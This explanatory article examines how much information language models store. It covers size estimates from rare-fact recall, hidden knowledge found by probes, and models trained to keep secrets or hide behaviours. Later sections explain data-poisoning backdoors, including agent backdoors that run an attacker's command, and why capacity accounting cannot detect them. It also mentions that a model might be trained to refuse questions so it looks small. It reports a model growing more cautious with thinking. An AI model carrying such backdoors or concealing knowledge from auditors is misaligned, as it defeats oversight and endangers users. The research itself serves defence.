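An earlier version of Li's paper deducted a point for every wrong answer. Two outside reviewers found that tier scores could be negative according to the paper, but its code raised negative scores to zero.

Raising negative scores to zero had a large effect on the size estimates. Small models often guess on hard questions, so deductions for wrong answers can push their scores in the hard tiers below zero. Raising those scores to zero helps small models more than large ones, which flattens the fitted line, so the same high score corresponds to a much larger model. With the deduction, the revised paper puts GPT-5.5 at 4.9 trillion parameters if negative scores become zero and at 1.5 trillion if they don't.

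In response, Li dropped the deduction, so no score can be negative. He also removed the 89 defective questions and now reports bands alongside the estimates. But the estimates still depend on the scoring rule. With a one-point deduction and negative tier scores raised to zero, the estimate for GPT-4.1 falls from 2.2 trillion to 1.2 trillion parameters, while the estimate for Claude Opus 4.7 rises from 538 billion to 1.2 trillion. The deduction favours Opus because Opus more often declines to answer when GPT-4.1 would guess.

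We can't tell from the open models which rule is right. The fit is slightly better with the deduction ($R^2$ of 0.934 instead of 0.910), and Li prefers the simpler rule because it leaves nothing to tune. That is reasonable, but the 3.2-fold band doesn't include the uncertainty from choosing between the rules.

The revised paper is also inconsistent in places. The method's estimate for Nemotron-70B is about 490 billion parameters in the text but 86 billion in the results table. Li discloses that a coding agent ran the experiments and wrote the paper under his direction.

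A second method uses famous texts instead of obscure facts. Nikolić (2026), in *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization*, gave models fragments of texts such as *Alice in Wonderland* and checked how often they predicted the next word correctly. Larger models did so more often. Nikolić combined each model's results across many texts and fragment lengths into one number and related it to size in 19 open models, with an $R^2$ of 0.95. A separate statistical test estimates a model's size by comparing it with models of known size, and the final result is the higher of the two estimates.

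Nikolić calls these results conservative lower bounds, and his estimates were below the true size for all 16 open mixture-of-experts models he tested. But the method assumes that famous texts are about equally common in every developer's training data and that size matters more than any other difference between models. A developer who trained a small model unusually long on classic books could break both assumptions.

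### Facts take up space, but skills can shrink

Li separates incompressible facts, such as founding years, from skills, such as reasoning and following instructions. A model can use a compact rule to perform a skill, as the networks that learned division modulo a prime did, and better training can lead to a more compact rule.

The two should therefore change differently over time. According to a trend called the Densing Law, capability per parameter doubles about every 3.5 months. If knowledge of rare facts followed this trend, a new model would match one twice its size from 3.5 months earlier. Doubling a model's size adds about 4.5 percentage points to its score on Li's scale, so scores at a fixed size would rise by 1.29 percentage points per month.

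Li tested this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed size, scores rose by only 0.0013 per month (95% confidence interval −0.0004 to 0.0033), which was not statistically significant. Scores on reasoning benchmarks rose much faster. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, they rose by about 2 percentage points per month at a fixed size across 30 models.

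The result rules out a doubling every 3.5 months, but not slower progress. At the upper end of the interval, a new model would know as many rare facts as a model almost twice its size from a year earlier. Li's conclusion that factual capacity "does not compress" also goes further than the theory supports. Incompressibility sets a minimum number of bits per fact, but developers could still use more of a model's capacity for facts. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments suggest that repeating rare facts more often or removing junk from the training data could raise fact scores without making the model larger.

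For safety testing, the difference between the two trends matters more than the exact slope for facts. A 30-billion-parameter model from 2026 may know about as many obscure founding years as one of the same size from 2024 and still be far better at science, so testers can't infer a limit on its skills from a limit on how many facts it can hold.

### What refusals hide

Li's size estimate for Claude Opus 4.8 is less than a sixth of his estimate for Opus 4.6 with thinking, a mode in which the model reasons at length before answering. He attributes the drop to more frequent refusals rather than to a smaller model, since "I don't know" scores zero whether or not the model knows the fact.

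The tier 5 results fit this explanation. Without thinking, Opus 4.6 got 77% of those questions right and 7% wrong, which leaves about 16% that it declined to answer. Opus 4.8 got 41% right and 4% wrong, and declined about 55%.

But a model that had lost those facts, and was honest about it, could produce the same numbers. Another of Li's tests makes the comparison between Opus versions less reliable. When two models share the same weights, they often give the same wrong answer to an obscure question. GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro did so on 56% of the rare-fact questions that both got wrong. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 did so on none of 15, which suggests that Anthropic retrained the model or changed it substantially between those versions, so its size could have changed too.

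DeepSeek V4 Pro provides better evidence, because its size is public and the comparison is between two modes of one model.

| DeepSeek V4 Pro (1.6 trillion parameters) | Tier 5 right | Tier 5 wrong | Estimated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without thinking | 34% | 2% | 181 billion |
| With thinking | 84% | 12% | 2.2 trillion |

Thinking can help a model recall a fact or decide to answer, but it can't supply the founding year of an obscure town if the weights don't contain it. Apart from some lucky guesses, the facts behind the additional right answers must already have been in the model. A tester who used only the ordinary mode would have missed more than half of what the model could answer in tier 5.

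No single mode is reliably best for finding out what a model knows. Thinking raised the score in 18 of the 30 pairs that Li compared, and the average gain across all 30 was 2.3 points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11 points lower with thinking, and Li suspects that it became more cautious.

A model's answers therefore give only a lower bound on the information it stores. Answering correctly more often than guessing would allow shows that it has the information, but it may also have information about questions it refuses or gets wrong. Better prompts can raise the lower bound, but no number of failed attempts can establish an upper bound.

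The lower bound is on the facts a model knows, and converting it into a parameter count can overestimate the model's size. DeepSeek V4 Flash has 284 billion parameters, but its score without thinking corresponds to 1.5 trillion. The fitted line describes a typical model, and DeepSeek V4 Flash may have learned rare facts unusually well for its size.

For capacity accounting, underestimating a model's size is more dangerous than overestimating it. Suppose DeepSeek had kept V4 Pro's size secret and a tester had relied on the estimate of 181 billion parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, the tester would have concluded that the model could hold at most 362 billion bits. The model actually has 1.6 trillion parameters, so its limit at the same rate is 3.2 trillion bits, nearly nine times as much.

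A model can also hold facts that the test doesn't cover. Li found that models know a fact if text often states it, and some facts about famous subjects are rarely stated. For subjects with articles in at least 16 language editions of Wikipedia, models got 73% of questions about names right but only 47% of questions about founding years. The test samples public facts like these, so it would reveal little about a model whose developer had trained it repeatedly on private records.

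Someone who wants a model to look small could train it to decline obscure questions. Nikolić explicitly assumes that nobody is trying to distort the results. Pine AI, Li's company, lists a note on how easily an operator could manipulate the estimate, and a second version of the test that adds a range to allow for refusals and holds back some questions. Testers who have the weights can also look for facts in the model's internal state.

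## Facts a model encodes but does not state

Each layer of a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for every token, and the next layer takes those numbers as input. A hidden state can contain information that never appears in the model's answers. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) proposed a formal definition of hidden knowledge and tested three open models for it.

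### Ranking right answers above wrong ones

One reply is a poor test of what a model knows, because the reply can change with the wording of the question or by chance. Gekhman and colleagues instead look at how the model ranks many possible answers. A scoring function uses the model to give each answer a number. The model's knowledge of a fact, $K$, is the share of pairs, each made of one right and one wrong answer, in which the right answer scores higher:

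$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

Suppose the question is who wrote an invented novel, *The Tin Orchard*, and the author is Mira Halden.

| Answer | Right? | Output probability | Score from hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomas Reed | no | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Mira Halden | yes | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| Ana Duarte | no | 0.10 | 0.20 |
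| Joseph Okoro | no | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| M. Halden | yes | 0.01 | 0.50 |

Two right answers and three wrong ones make six pairs. Output probability ranks "Mira Halden" above two of the wrong answers and "M. Halden" above none, so $K$ is 2/6, or 0.33. The score from hidden states ranks "Mira Halden" above all three and "M. Halden" above two, so $K$ is 5/6, or 0.83. Full knowledge requires a $K$ of 1, which neither score reaches.

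An external scoring function may use only the model's output probabilities, while an internal one may also use its hidden states. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal function gives a higher average $K$ than every external function, by more than chance would explain.

A function that ignored the model and looked up the answers in an encyclopedia would pass this test, so Gekhman and colleagues also rule out functions fitted to the facts being tested.

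### A 40% gap in three models

The researchers tested Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions each. The questions asked whom a person married, which company makes a product, which label represents a musician, or who wrote a book. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. Another language model marked the answers as right or wrong, and a manual check found that it was more than 99% accurate.

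The researchers tried three external functions: the probability of the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model calls the answer correct when asked to judge it. Their internal function was a linear probe, a classifier that multiplies each number in a hidden state by a weight and adds the results. They trained it on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer.

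The probe's training set contained only questions that the model had answered correctly. A mixture of known and unknown questions might have taught the probe to recognize which questions the model can answer, rather than which answers are right.

The probe gave a higher $K$ than any external function for all four kinds of question in all three models. On average, its $K$ was 40% higher than that of the best external function, a relative gap like that between 0.50 and 0.70. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama, which implies about 49% for Mistral. Asking the model to judge an answer was always the best external method, and it worked especially well for Llama.

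In one example, Gemma was asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. It gave "BMW" a probability of 76%, and BMW does make an engine called the B58. The test compared 8 pairs of answers, each with one right and one wrong. The right answer scored higher in 3 pairs by output probability, in 5 when Gemma judged each answer, and in all 8 with the probe. The probe therefore had a perfect $K$, which measures only whether right answers score higher than wrong ones. It gave even its top answer, "Volvo Buses", only a 47% chance of being correct.

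### Right answers that never came up

For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. The figure fell to 7.2% under a stricter test, which also required that the model had produced no other wording of the answer and gave the answer a probability below 1%.

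The model could be more accurate if it produced these answers. Taking the most likely token at each step gave the right answer 21% of the time on average, and using the probe to choose among the 1,000 samples raised this to 24%. When the researchers added the missing correct answers to the samples, the probe's choice was right 32% of the time.

An answer can be missing from 1,000 samples even when the model's output probabilities clearly favor it over chance. If the answer has a probability of 1 in 10,000, about nine in ten sets of 1,000 samples will not include it. Encoding the answer would take 26.6 bits if a model knew nothing and had to choose among 100 million equally likely names. With this model's probabilities it takes 13.3 bits, so the outputs contain half of the information needed to identify the name.

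Ranking also demonstrates less information than recall. Picking the right name from a list of 100 shows at most 6.6 bits of knowledge, because the list supplies the rest. A fact that a model can only recognize may therefore use much less of its capacity than one it can state.

### Did the probe learn the task itself?

The main objection to such results is that a probe is itself a trained model. If it learns to solve the task from its training examples, its success is weak evidence of what the original model encodes.

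*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) describes a way to check whether a probe's accuracy reflects what the model encodes or what the probe itself has memorized. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as nouns and verbs, from the hidden states of an older language model. Then they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and trained the same kinds of probe to predict those tags. The model can't have learned tags that the researchers made up, so a probe has to memorize them. A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the random ones right. A probe with an extra layer got 97.3% of the real tags and 92.8% of the random ones right. The second probe's high accuracy on real tags is therefore much weaker evidence that the model encodes parts of speech.

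Testing a probe on random tags isn't a perfect check either. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on these tags dropped substantially when the hidden states came from a model with random weights. The paper points out that the score therefore depends partly on the hidden states, not only on how much the probe can memorize.

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, charge the probe for its own information. Suppose that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the correct tags. To send them to Bob, she can describe a trained probe and then correct its mistakes. The cost is

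$$\text{total bits} = \text{bits for the probe} + \text{bits for the tags, given the probe}.$$

A probe that memorizes the tags reduces the bits needed to send them but takes more bits to describe. Alice can also avoid describing the probe. She sends Bob a small batch of tags, they both train the same probe on it, and she uses that probe to compress the next, larger batch. They repeat this until Bob has all the tags. If the probe needs many examples to learn, the early batches compress badly and the total number of bits is high.

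Description length distinguished real structure from memorization even in the model's lowest layer, where accuracy was misleading. The probe there was 96.3% accurate on random tags and 93.7% accurate on real ones, but the description length was 267,000 bits for the random tags and 163,000 for the real ones. One layer up, the description lengths were 470,000 bits for the random tags and 85,000 for the real ones.

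Gekhman and colleagues report neither a control task nor a description length, but their design addresses much of the objection. Their probe is linear, and they kept the test facts out of its training data. The 4,000 training labels contain at most 4,000 bits, and none of those bits are about who wrote a particular test book. Training on half as many questions worked almost as well, which suggests that the pattern was easy to find.

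The probe could still have learned a rule of thumb, for instance that famous record labels are too often the wrong answer. This would improve its ranking even if the model didn't know the individual facts. Probing a different model's hidden states, or using only the text of the answers, would help rule this out.

### How much is specific to the model, or already in its outputs

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from the question alone, whether a model would answer correctly. Probes that used another model's hidden states usually did about as well as probes that used the model's own. One reason is that models tend to succeed on the same questions, agreeing on about 80% of the factual ones. On questions where two models differed, using a model's own hidden states gave an advantage of about 5% for facts and none for mathematics. Probes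 for factual questions therefore detect some information specific to the model, but much of their accuracy can come from how hard the question is.

A probe may also detect recall instead of truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) found that when a wrong answer comes from a strong association learned in training, the model's hidden states look much like those behind a correct answer.

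Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, argue that most supposedly hidden knowledge is already in the output probabilities. They asked a model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. An internal probe ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time. The difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time. The score for "yes" was always higher, but usually by a wider margin when the conclusion was valid, so moving the cutoff between yes and no raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage in ranking was less than one percentage point.

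A badly placed cutoff can't explain the gap in *Inside-Out*, however, because Gekhman and colleagues compared rankings, which don't change when every answer's score shifts by the same amount. One of their external functions was almost the same as the measure Villuri and colleagues used, and the probe still beat it. The two studies also tested different things, since checking a short logical argument doesn't require rare facts. The 40% gap remains evidence of hidden knowledge in these three models, though better ways of using the outputs might shrink it.

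### Models trained to keep a secret

Nobody knows in advance what is hidden in an ordinary model. For *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) therefore trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. Some hinted at a secret word but never stated it. Others tailored their advice to the user's gender, or followed a coded instruction in the prompt.

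A second, smaller language model then had to guess the secret. Black-box methods, which use only the model's inputs and outputs, worked best, and the most successful of them recovered the gender and the coded instruction more than 90% of the time. White-box methods, which read the hidden states, also helped with those two secrets, but less. Almost nothing worked well on the secret word when the questions were directly about it. A model can refuse such a question without using the word internally, so its hidden states may not contain the word at that moment.

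As a control, the researchers applied the white-box methods to the original models, which had no secrets. The methods gave no benefit there, except a small one for the coded instruction, which the original model could already partly decode. The researchers also found that an earlier version of their test was too easy because its training data contained little besides the secret, which left an unrealistically clear trace in the hidden states. The final version mixes in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

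Later methods recovered the secret word more often. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to take another model's hidden states as input and answer questions about them in plain English. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) tested such an oracle on models with varying degrees of secrecy. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) compared the hidden states of secret-keeping models with those of the original model.

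| Reading method | Situation | Secret word recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier white-box method | Direct questions | 4% |
| Oracle of Karvonen and colleagues | Direct questions | 21% |
| Oracle in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* | Models that give hints | up to 93% |
| *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* | Conversations with hints | top of a shortlist in 12 of 21 models |

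The last two rows come from easier cases, because a model that gives hints has to use the word internally. Recovery was lower for models that kept the secret more strictly. The oracles are also often wrong and don't indicate when they are unsure, so a tester who didn't know the secret would have trouble telling which guesses to believe.

Reading a model's hidden states can reveal less than asking it questions. Karvonen and colleagues trained models on facts about 100 invented people, and the models answered over 80% of open-ended questions correctly. When the open models processed only a person's name, oracles reading their hidden states recovered about 14% of the facts.

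*AuditBench* (2026) found similar variation for hidden behaviours, such as a secret loyalty. Average success across tools was 51% or 22%, depending on how the models had learned the behaviour and learned to conceal it. White-box tools raised success from 40% to 47% in one group of models, but the best black-box tools did better.

### Facts suppressed in real models

Secrets that researchers plant in a model may be easier or harder to find than ones that arise in commercial development. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied Chinese models that often refuse to discuss topics such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests or give false answers about them. They compiled 90 questions, with more than 1,500 true facts that a good answer might mention.

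Over ten answers to each question, one model with 8 billion parameters gave 26% of the facts. After fine-tuning on general examples of honesty, it gave 73%. The examples didn't cover the censored topics, so they can't have taught the model those facts. The best black-box methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but no method eliminated false answers. The models could often identify their own false answers, much as the models in *Inside-Out* were better at judging answers than producing them. When asked to check an answer as if another model had written it, they did almost as well as an uncensored model.

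### The remainder changes with the reading method

Subtraction requires a figure for the part of a model's capacity that researchers have already explained. If $C$ is the capacity and $E_r$ is the number of bits that reading method $r$ reveals, the remainder is

$$R_r = C - E_r.$$

The remainder depends on $r$ as well as on the model. In the censored model, better elicitation moved about 700 facts from the unexplained part to the explained part, although the original weights already contained them. Refusals on tests of rare facts also leave stored facts in the unexplained part. Using several methods helps, but researchers can't simply add up the results, because two methods may reveal the same fact.

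The error can go in either direction. A weak method leaves known facts in the remainder, making it look too large. A probe that solves part of the task itself credits the model with information it doesn't have, which makes the remainder look too small and could falsely reassure a tester.

Even recovering every censored fact would hardly change the total. At a generous 20 bits each, 700 facts take 14,000 bits. A model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 16 billion bits at 2 bits per parameter, so those facts would fill less than a millionth of its capacity.

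## A backdoor planted with 250 documents

A backdoor can take up even less of a model's capacity than 700 censored facts. Attackers can plant one by data poisoning, which means adding training documents that link a trigger to some unwanted behaviour. Much training data comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

Earlier experiments assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so the same percentage means more documents, which makes the attack look less practical. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* and found that the attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data.

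### The same number at every size

The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model got about 20 training tokens per parameter, and at the two smaller sizes they also trained models on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through the data and ran every combination with three random seeds.

The poisoned model was meant to write normally until the trigger appeared in its prompt, then produce gibberish. To measure this, the researchers compared the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. They considered an increase of 50 enough to make the text noticeably worse.

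With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every size. With 100, the attack failed. The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens, a share of the data that shrinks as the model grows:

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share from 250 poisoned documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

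Gibberish is a crude behaviour, so the team also planted a backdoor that made a Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. Poisoned examples made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, but the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen.

Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the researchers planted the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, they needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to reach a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000 examples or 100,000. A formula they fitted to these runs implies that the hundredfold increase in data raises the number of poisoned examples needed by only about five. They caution that many other formulas would fit as well.

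Further training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switch backdoor. Training on German questions with English answers worked much faster. About 100 examples cut the backdoor's success rate to below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo, and 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. But those examples oppose the planted behaviour, so a developer could only use this method against behaviours they had thought of. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a backdoor from early training survives the full process that turns a raw model into an assistant.

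### Backdoors in agents

Hu, Hu and colleagues did test this, with a more dangerous behaviour, in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). Their models were agents that issue commands to a computer, and the backdoor made them run an attacker's command on the user's machine. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. They then trained the models only on clean data, first with example answers, then with pairs of better and worse answers, and finally with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results.

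The study compared two triggers, a rare string that an attacker would have to place where the agent reads it and a kind of file path that can occur in a user's own request. The table shows the share of test prompts on which at least one of 32 attempts produced the command, averaged over three seeds.

| Trigger and model size | After initial training | After example answers | After preference pairs | After reinforcement learning |
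|---|---|---|---|---|
| File path, 0.6 billion | 8.0% | 14.2% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| File path, 1.7 billion | 2.9% | 55.9% | 56.0% | 51.9% |
| File path, 4 billion | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
| Rare string, 0.6 billion | 0.4% | 3.1% | 3.9% | 2.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7 billion | 1.1% | 6.8% | 6.9% | 4.0% |
| Rare string, 4 billion | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |

Success was low after initial training because the models hadn't yet learned the format in which agents receive requests. It rose once they learned that format, and the later training stages changed it little.

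The averages cover a wide range of results. For the file path in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the final figure ranged from 24% to 84% depending on the seed. Counting every attempt separately gives lower numbers, 51% for the largest model and 0.7% for the smallest. All these results come from the more effective of two kinds of poisoned document. With the other kind, average success stayed below 4% at every model size and stage.

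Ordinary tests would not have exposed the backdoor. Without the trigger, the finished models produced the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and models trained on clean data never produced it. On general benchmarks after initial training, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5%, compared with 58.3% for a clean one.

This attack needed far more than 250 documents. A share of 0.1% is roughly half a million documents. With 250, the success rate was zero at all three model sizes. The 4-billion-parameter model responded to the rare string on 1.4% of prompts with 2,500 documents, but on only 0.8% with 50,000. A smaller model trained on less text reached 21% with the same 50,000. Hu and colleagues ran each of these smaller document counts only once, so the differences may be mostly noise.

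*SilentCall* (2026) reports a threshold for another agent behaviour, a hidden call to a software tool. The researchers planted it by fine-tuning a model with 4 billion parameters. In 161 runs, no model trained on fewer than 750 poisoned examples reached a 90% success rate, even when almost half the data was poisoned. With about 1,000 or more examples, success was common, and adding clean data didn't prevent it. The figure of 250 therefore applies to one simple behaviour, and the number needed varies with the behaviour the attacker wants and the training that follows.

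### The size of a backdoor and the error in the sum

The number of documents needed to teach a backdoor is a poor guide to how much space the backdoor takes up in the weights. Memorizing all 420,000 poisoned tokens word for word would take about 7 million bits, but the model only has to learn the rule that the documents share.

As calculated earlier, a trigger of five random tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 takes 83 bits to specify. A response of five tokens takes as many again:

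$$2 \times 5 \times \log_2 100{,}000 \approx 166 \text{ bits}.$$

The backdoor takes up less space than the facts about four of Allen-Zhu and Li's invented people. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 13 billion parameters holds 26 billion bits. A 1% error in measuring that capacity would be 260 million bits, about 1.6 million times the size of the backdoor. To detect the backdoor by subtracting the explained information from the total, researchers would need to know both to within about one part in 160 million. Published estimates of capacity are far less precise, since the figures from biographies and from random strings differ by 80%.

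The estimate of 166 bits rests on several assumptions, the most important being that the model can already produce the behaviour. A model trained on web text can already produce gibberish, German and computer commands, so the weights only need to connect them to the trigger. A backdoor that released new information would take more bits. Printing a secret one-megabyte file, for example, would add 8 million bits, though that is still only 3% of the measurement error.

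The estimate also assumes efficient storage, but training might spread the connection over many weights and use far more bits than the minimum. Even at a thousand times the minimum, the backdoor would take 166,000 bits, and the measurement error would still be over 1,500 times larger. A trigger made of common words would need fewer bits than one made of random tokens. The figure of 2 bits per parameter is extrapolated from much smaller models, but no plausible correction to it would make the measurement error smaller than the backdoor.

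A model with no capacity to spare isn't safe either. Training could make room for 166 bits by storing a few facts less accurately.

### Memorization capacity

A different kind of capacity does determine whether a backdoor is possible, at least for simple classifiers. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) examines how much freedom a classifier has in labeling inputs that never occur in normal data.

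Manoj and Blum study yes/no tasks such as filtering spam. An attacker takes spam emails, adds a small mark that leaves them recognizable as spam, labels them "not spam" and adds them to the training data. The attack succeeds if the trained filter lets through nearly all spam with the mark and still works on normal email. They assume that at least one classifier that training could choose labels all normal inputs correctly, and that training finds a classifier with no errors on the training data if one exists.

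Let $H$ be the set of classifiers that training can choose from, $D$ the distribution of normal inputs and $h^*$ the correct classifier. Now pick $k$ separate, nonempty sets of inputs, $X_1, \dots, X_k$, and give each set a label $b_i$, either yes or no. $H$ can memorize these sets if, for every one of the $2^k$ ways to choose the labels, it contains a classifier $\hat h$ with

$$\hat h(x) = b_i \text{ for all } x \in X_i, \qquad \Pr_{x \sim D}\bigl[\hat h(x) = h^*(x)\bigr] = 1.$$

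The memorization capacity is the largest number $k$ of input sets that can take arbitrary labels without any change in behaviour on normal data.

Manoj and Blum call the sets irrelevant because normal data practically never falls in them. This follows from the definition. If normal inputs fell in $X_1$ with positive probability, a classifier that gave $X_1$ the wrong label would disagree with $h^*$ on those inputs, which the second condition rules out.

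Memorization capacity can't exceed the VC dimension. Taking one input from each of the $k$ sets gives $k$ inputs that $H$ can label in every possible way, so the VC dimension is at least $k$. A model in a file of $C$ bits has a VC dimension of at most $C$, so its memorization capacity is also at most $C$. For 13 billion parameters in bf16, that limit is 208 billion, which is far too high to rule out a backdoor, since a backdoor needs a memorization capacity of only one.

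### A direction that normal data never uses

A linear classifier shows where the freedom comes from. Suppose it has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and answers yes when

$$w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 > 0.$$

In normal data, $x_1$ lies between −5 and 5 but is never zero, and $x_2$ is always zero. The correct answer is yes when $x_1$ is positive. Any classifier with $w_1 = 1$ gets every normal input right, whatever the value of $w_2$, because $w_2$ is always multiplied by zero. A trigger that sets $x_2$ to 1 makes that weight matter:

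| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $w_2 = 0$ | $w_2 = 10$ | $w_2 = -10$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0), normal | yes | yes | yes |
| (−3, 0), normal | no | no | no |
| (3, 1), with trigger | yes | yes | no |
| (−3, 1), with trigger | no | yes | no |

The classifier answers yes to every input with the trigger when $w_2 = 10$, and no when $w_2 = -10$. No test on normal data can distinguish the three classifiers. The inputs with the trigger form one set that can take either label, so the memorization capacity is at least one.

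More generally, if a linear classifier has $d$ inputs and normal data only varies in $s$ independent directions, the memorization capacity is at least $d - s$. For example, if a spam filter has a weight for each of 10,000 words, and ten of those words never appear in ordinary email, it can store at least ten independent triggers.

### Why spare capacity permits a backdoor

Manoj and Blum prove that an attacker can plant a backdoor if $H$ can memorize the set of inputs with some available trigger. Memorizing the set means that $H$ contains a classifier that gives those inputs the attacker's label and still gets normal data right. This classifier makes no errors on the clean or poisoned examples, so training can reach zero errors on the combined data.

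Training might pick a different classifier with zero errors, but the backdoor would still work. With enough examples from a source, any classifier in $H$ that gets them all right will very probably also get nearly all new inputs from that source right. This applies separately to the clean and the poisoned examples, so whichever classifier training picks will work on normal data and also respond to the trigger.

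The number of poisoned examples that guarantees success is on the order of

$$\frac{\text{VC}(H) + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the attack may fail, and $\delta$ is the probability that the whole attack fails. The number of clean examples doesn't appear in the formula. Adding more clean data can make the poisoned share as small as one likes without stopping the attack, which is the pattern that Souly and colleagues found in language models four years later.

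The formula doesn't explain why larger models needed no more poisoned documents than smaller ones. It gives a number of documents that is always enough, and that number usually grows with the number of parameters because VC dimension does. A particular attack may need far fewer, so the finding doesn't contradict the formula.

### Why zero capacity rules one out

Conversely, if the memorization capacity for sets of inputs with a trigger is zero, no attack of this kind can succeed. Suppose one did. Let $X$ be the set of inputs with the trigger that now get the attacker's label but should get a different one.

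If normal data fell in $X$ with positive probability, the poisoned classifier would make errors on normal data, which the attack must avoid. So $X$ must be irrelevant. But then $H$ contains two classifiers, the correct one and the poisoned one, that agree on normal data and disagree on $X$. $X$ can therefore take either label, so the memorization capacity is at least one, which contradicts the assumption.

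Capacity can be zero. Suppose normal inputs fill a disc, with some probability in every part of it, and each classifier is a straight line through the centre that labels one side yes and the other no. Turning the correct line by even a tiny angle changes the labels in two thin wedges. Normal data falls in those wedges, so a backdoor can't be added without causing errors that testing can find.

Normal data that covers every region prevents memorization only if the classifiers are also inflexible. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the correct label changes once in that range, and the classifiers may change label up to 11 times. A classifier can then flip the label at five isolated points, using two changes for each. The chance that a normal input lands exactly on one of these points is zero, so the memorization capacity is at least five.

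### Language models are far from zero

Language models are flexible, and almost none of their possible inputs are normal text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows $10^{5{,}000}$ different prompts of 1,000 tokens. The theorems concern yes/no classifiers, so they don't directly give a language model's memorization capacity, but the successful attacks show that language models have room for at least one backdoor.

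A developer who removed a model's spare capacity might make the model less accurate. The model uses some of that capacity for rare cases, and Feldman's proofs, discussed earlier, show that a model sometimes has to memorize such cases to be accurate.

In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) measured how removing memorization affects OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. They split the model's weights into components and ranked them by how sharply changing each one changes the average loss over a large sample of text. The model relied more on low-ranked components for memorized passages than for other text. Removing those components suppressed the recitation of memorized passages, including many that the researchers hadn't singled out.

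The edit also consistently reduced the model's ability to recall facts and do arithmetic. The model could still reason logically and answer questions from a text in the prompt. The researchers didn't test backdoors, so it is unknown whether this edit would remove one.

Limiting the influence of unusual training examples involves a similar trade-off. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, analyse a simplified model in which rare, extreme examples carry useful information. The learner reduces any value above a cutoff $\tau$ to the cutoff. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the data is poisoned, the error in what it learns is roughly

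$$\tau^{-\beta} + \varepsilon\,\tau^{\gamma},$$

leaving out constants. The $\tau^{-\beta}$ term is the useful information lost to the cutoff, and the $\varepsilon\,\tau^{\gamma}$ term is the influence of the poison. The exponents $\beta$ and $\gamma$ depend on the data.

If $\beta = \gamma = 1$ and one example in 10,000 is poisoned, the poison and the lost information each contribute 0.01 at a cutoff of 100. At a cutoff of 10, the poison contributes only 0.001, but the lost information contributes 0.1. At a cutoff of 1,000, the poison contributes 0.1 and the lost information 0.001. No cutoff removes the poison's influence without losing information. Halder and colleagues study how poison lowers a model's general quality, not whether a backdoor succeeds, so their result is only an analogy here.

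### When training can expose the poison

Manoj and Blum also prove that a defender can sometimes detect poisoned data during training. These results don't cover spotting a trigger once the model is in use, or backdoors built with cryptography.

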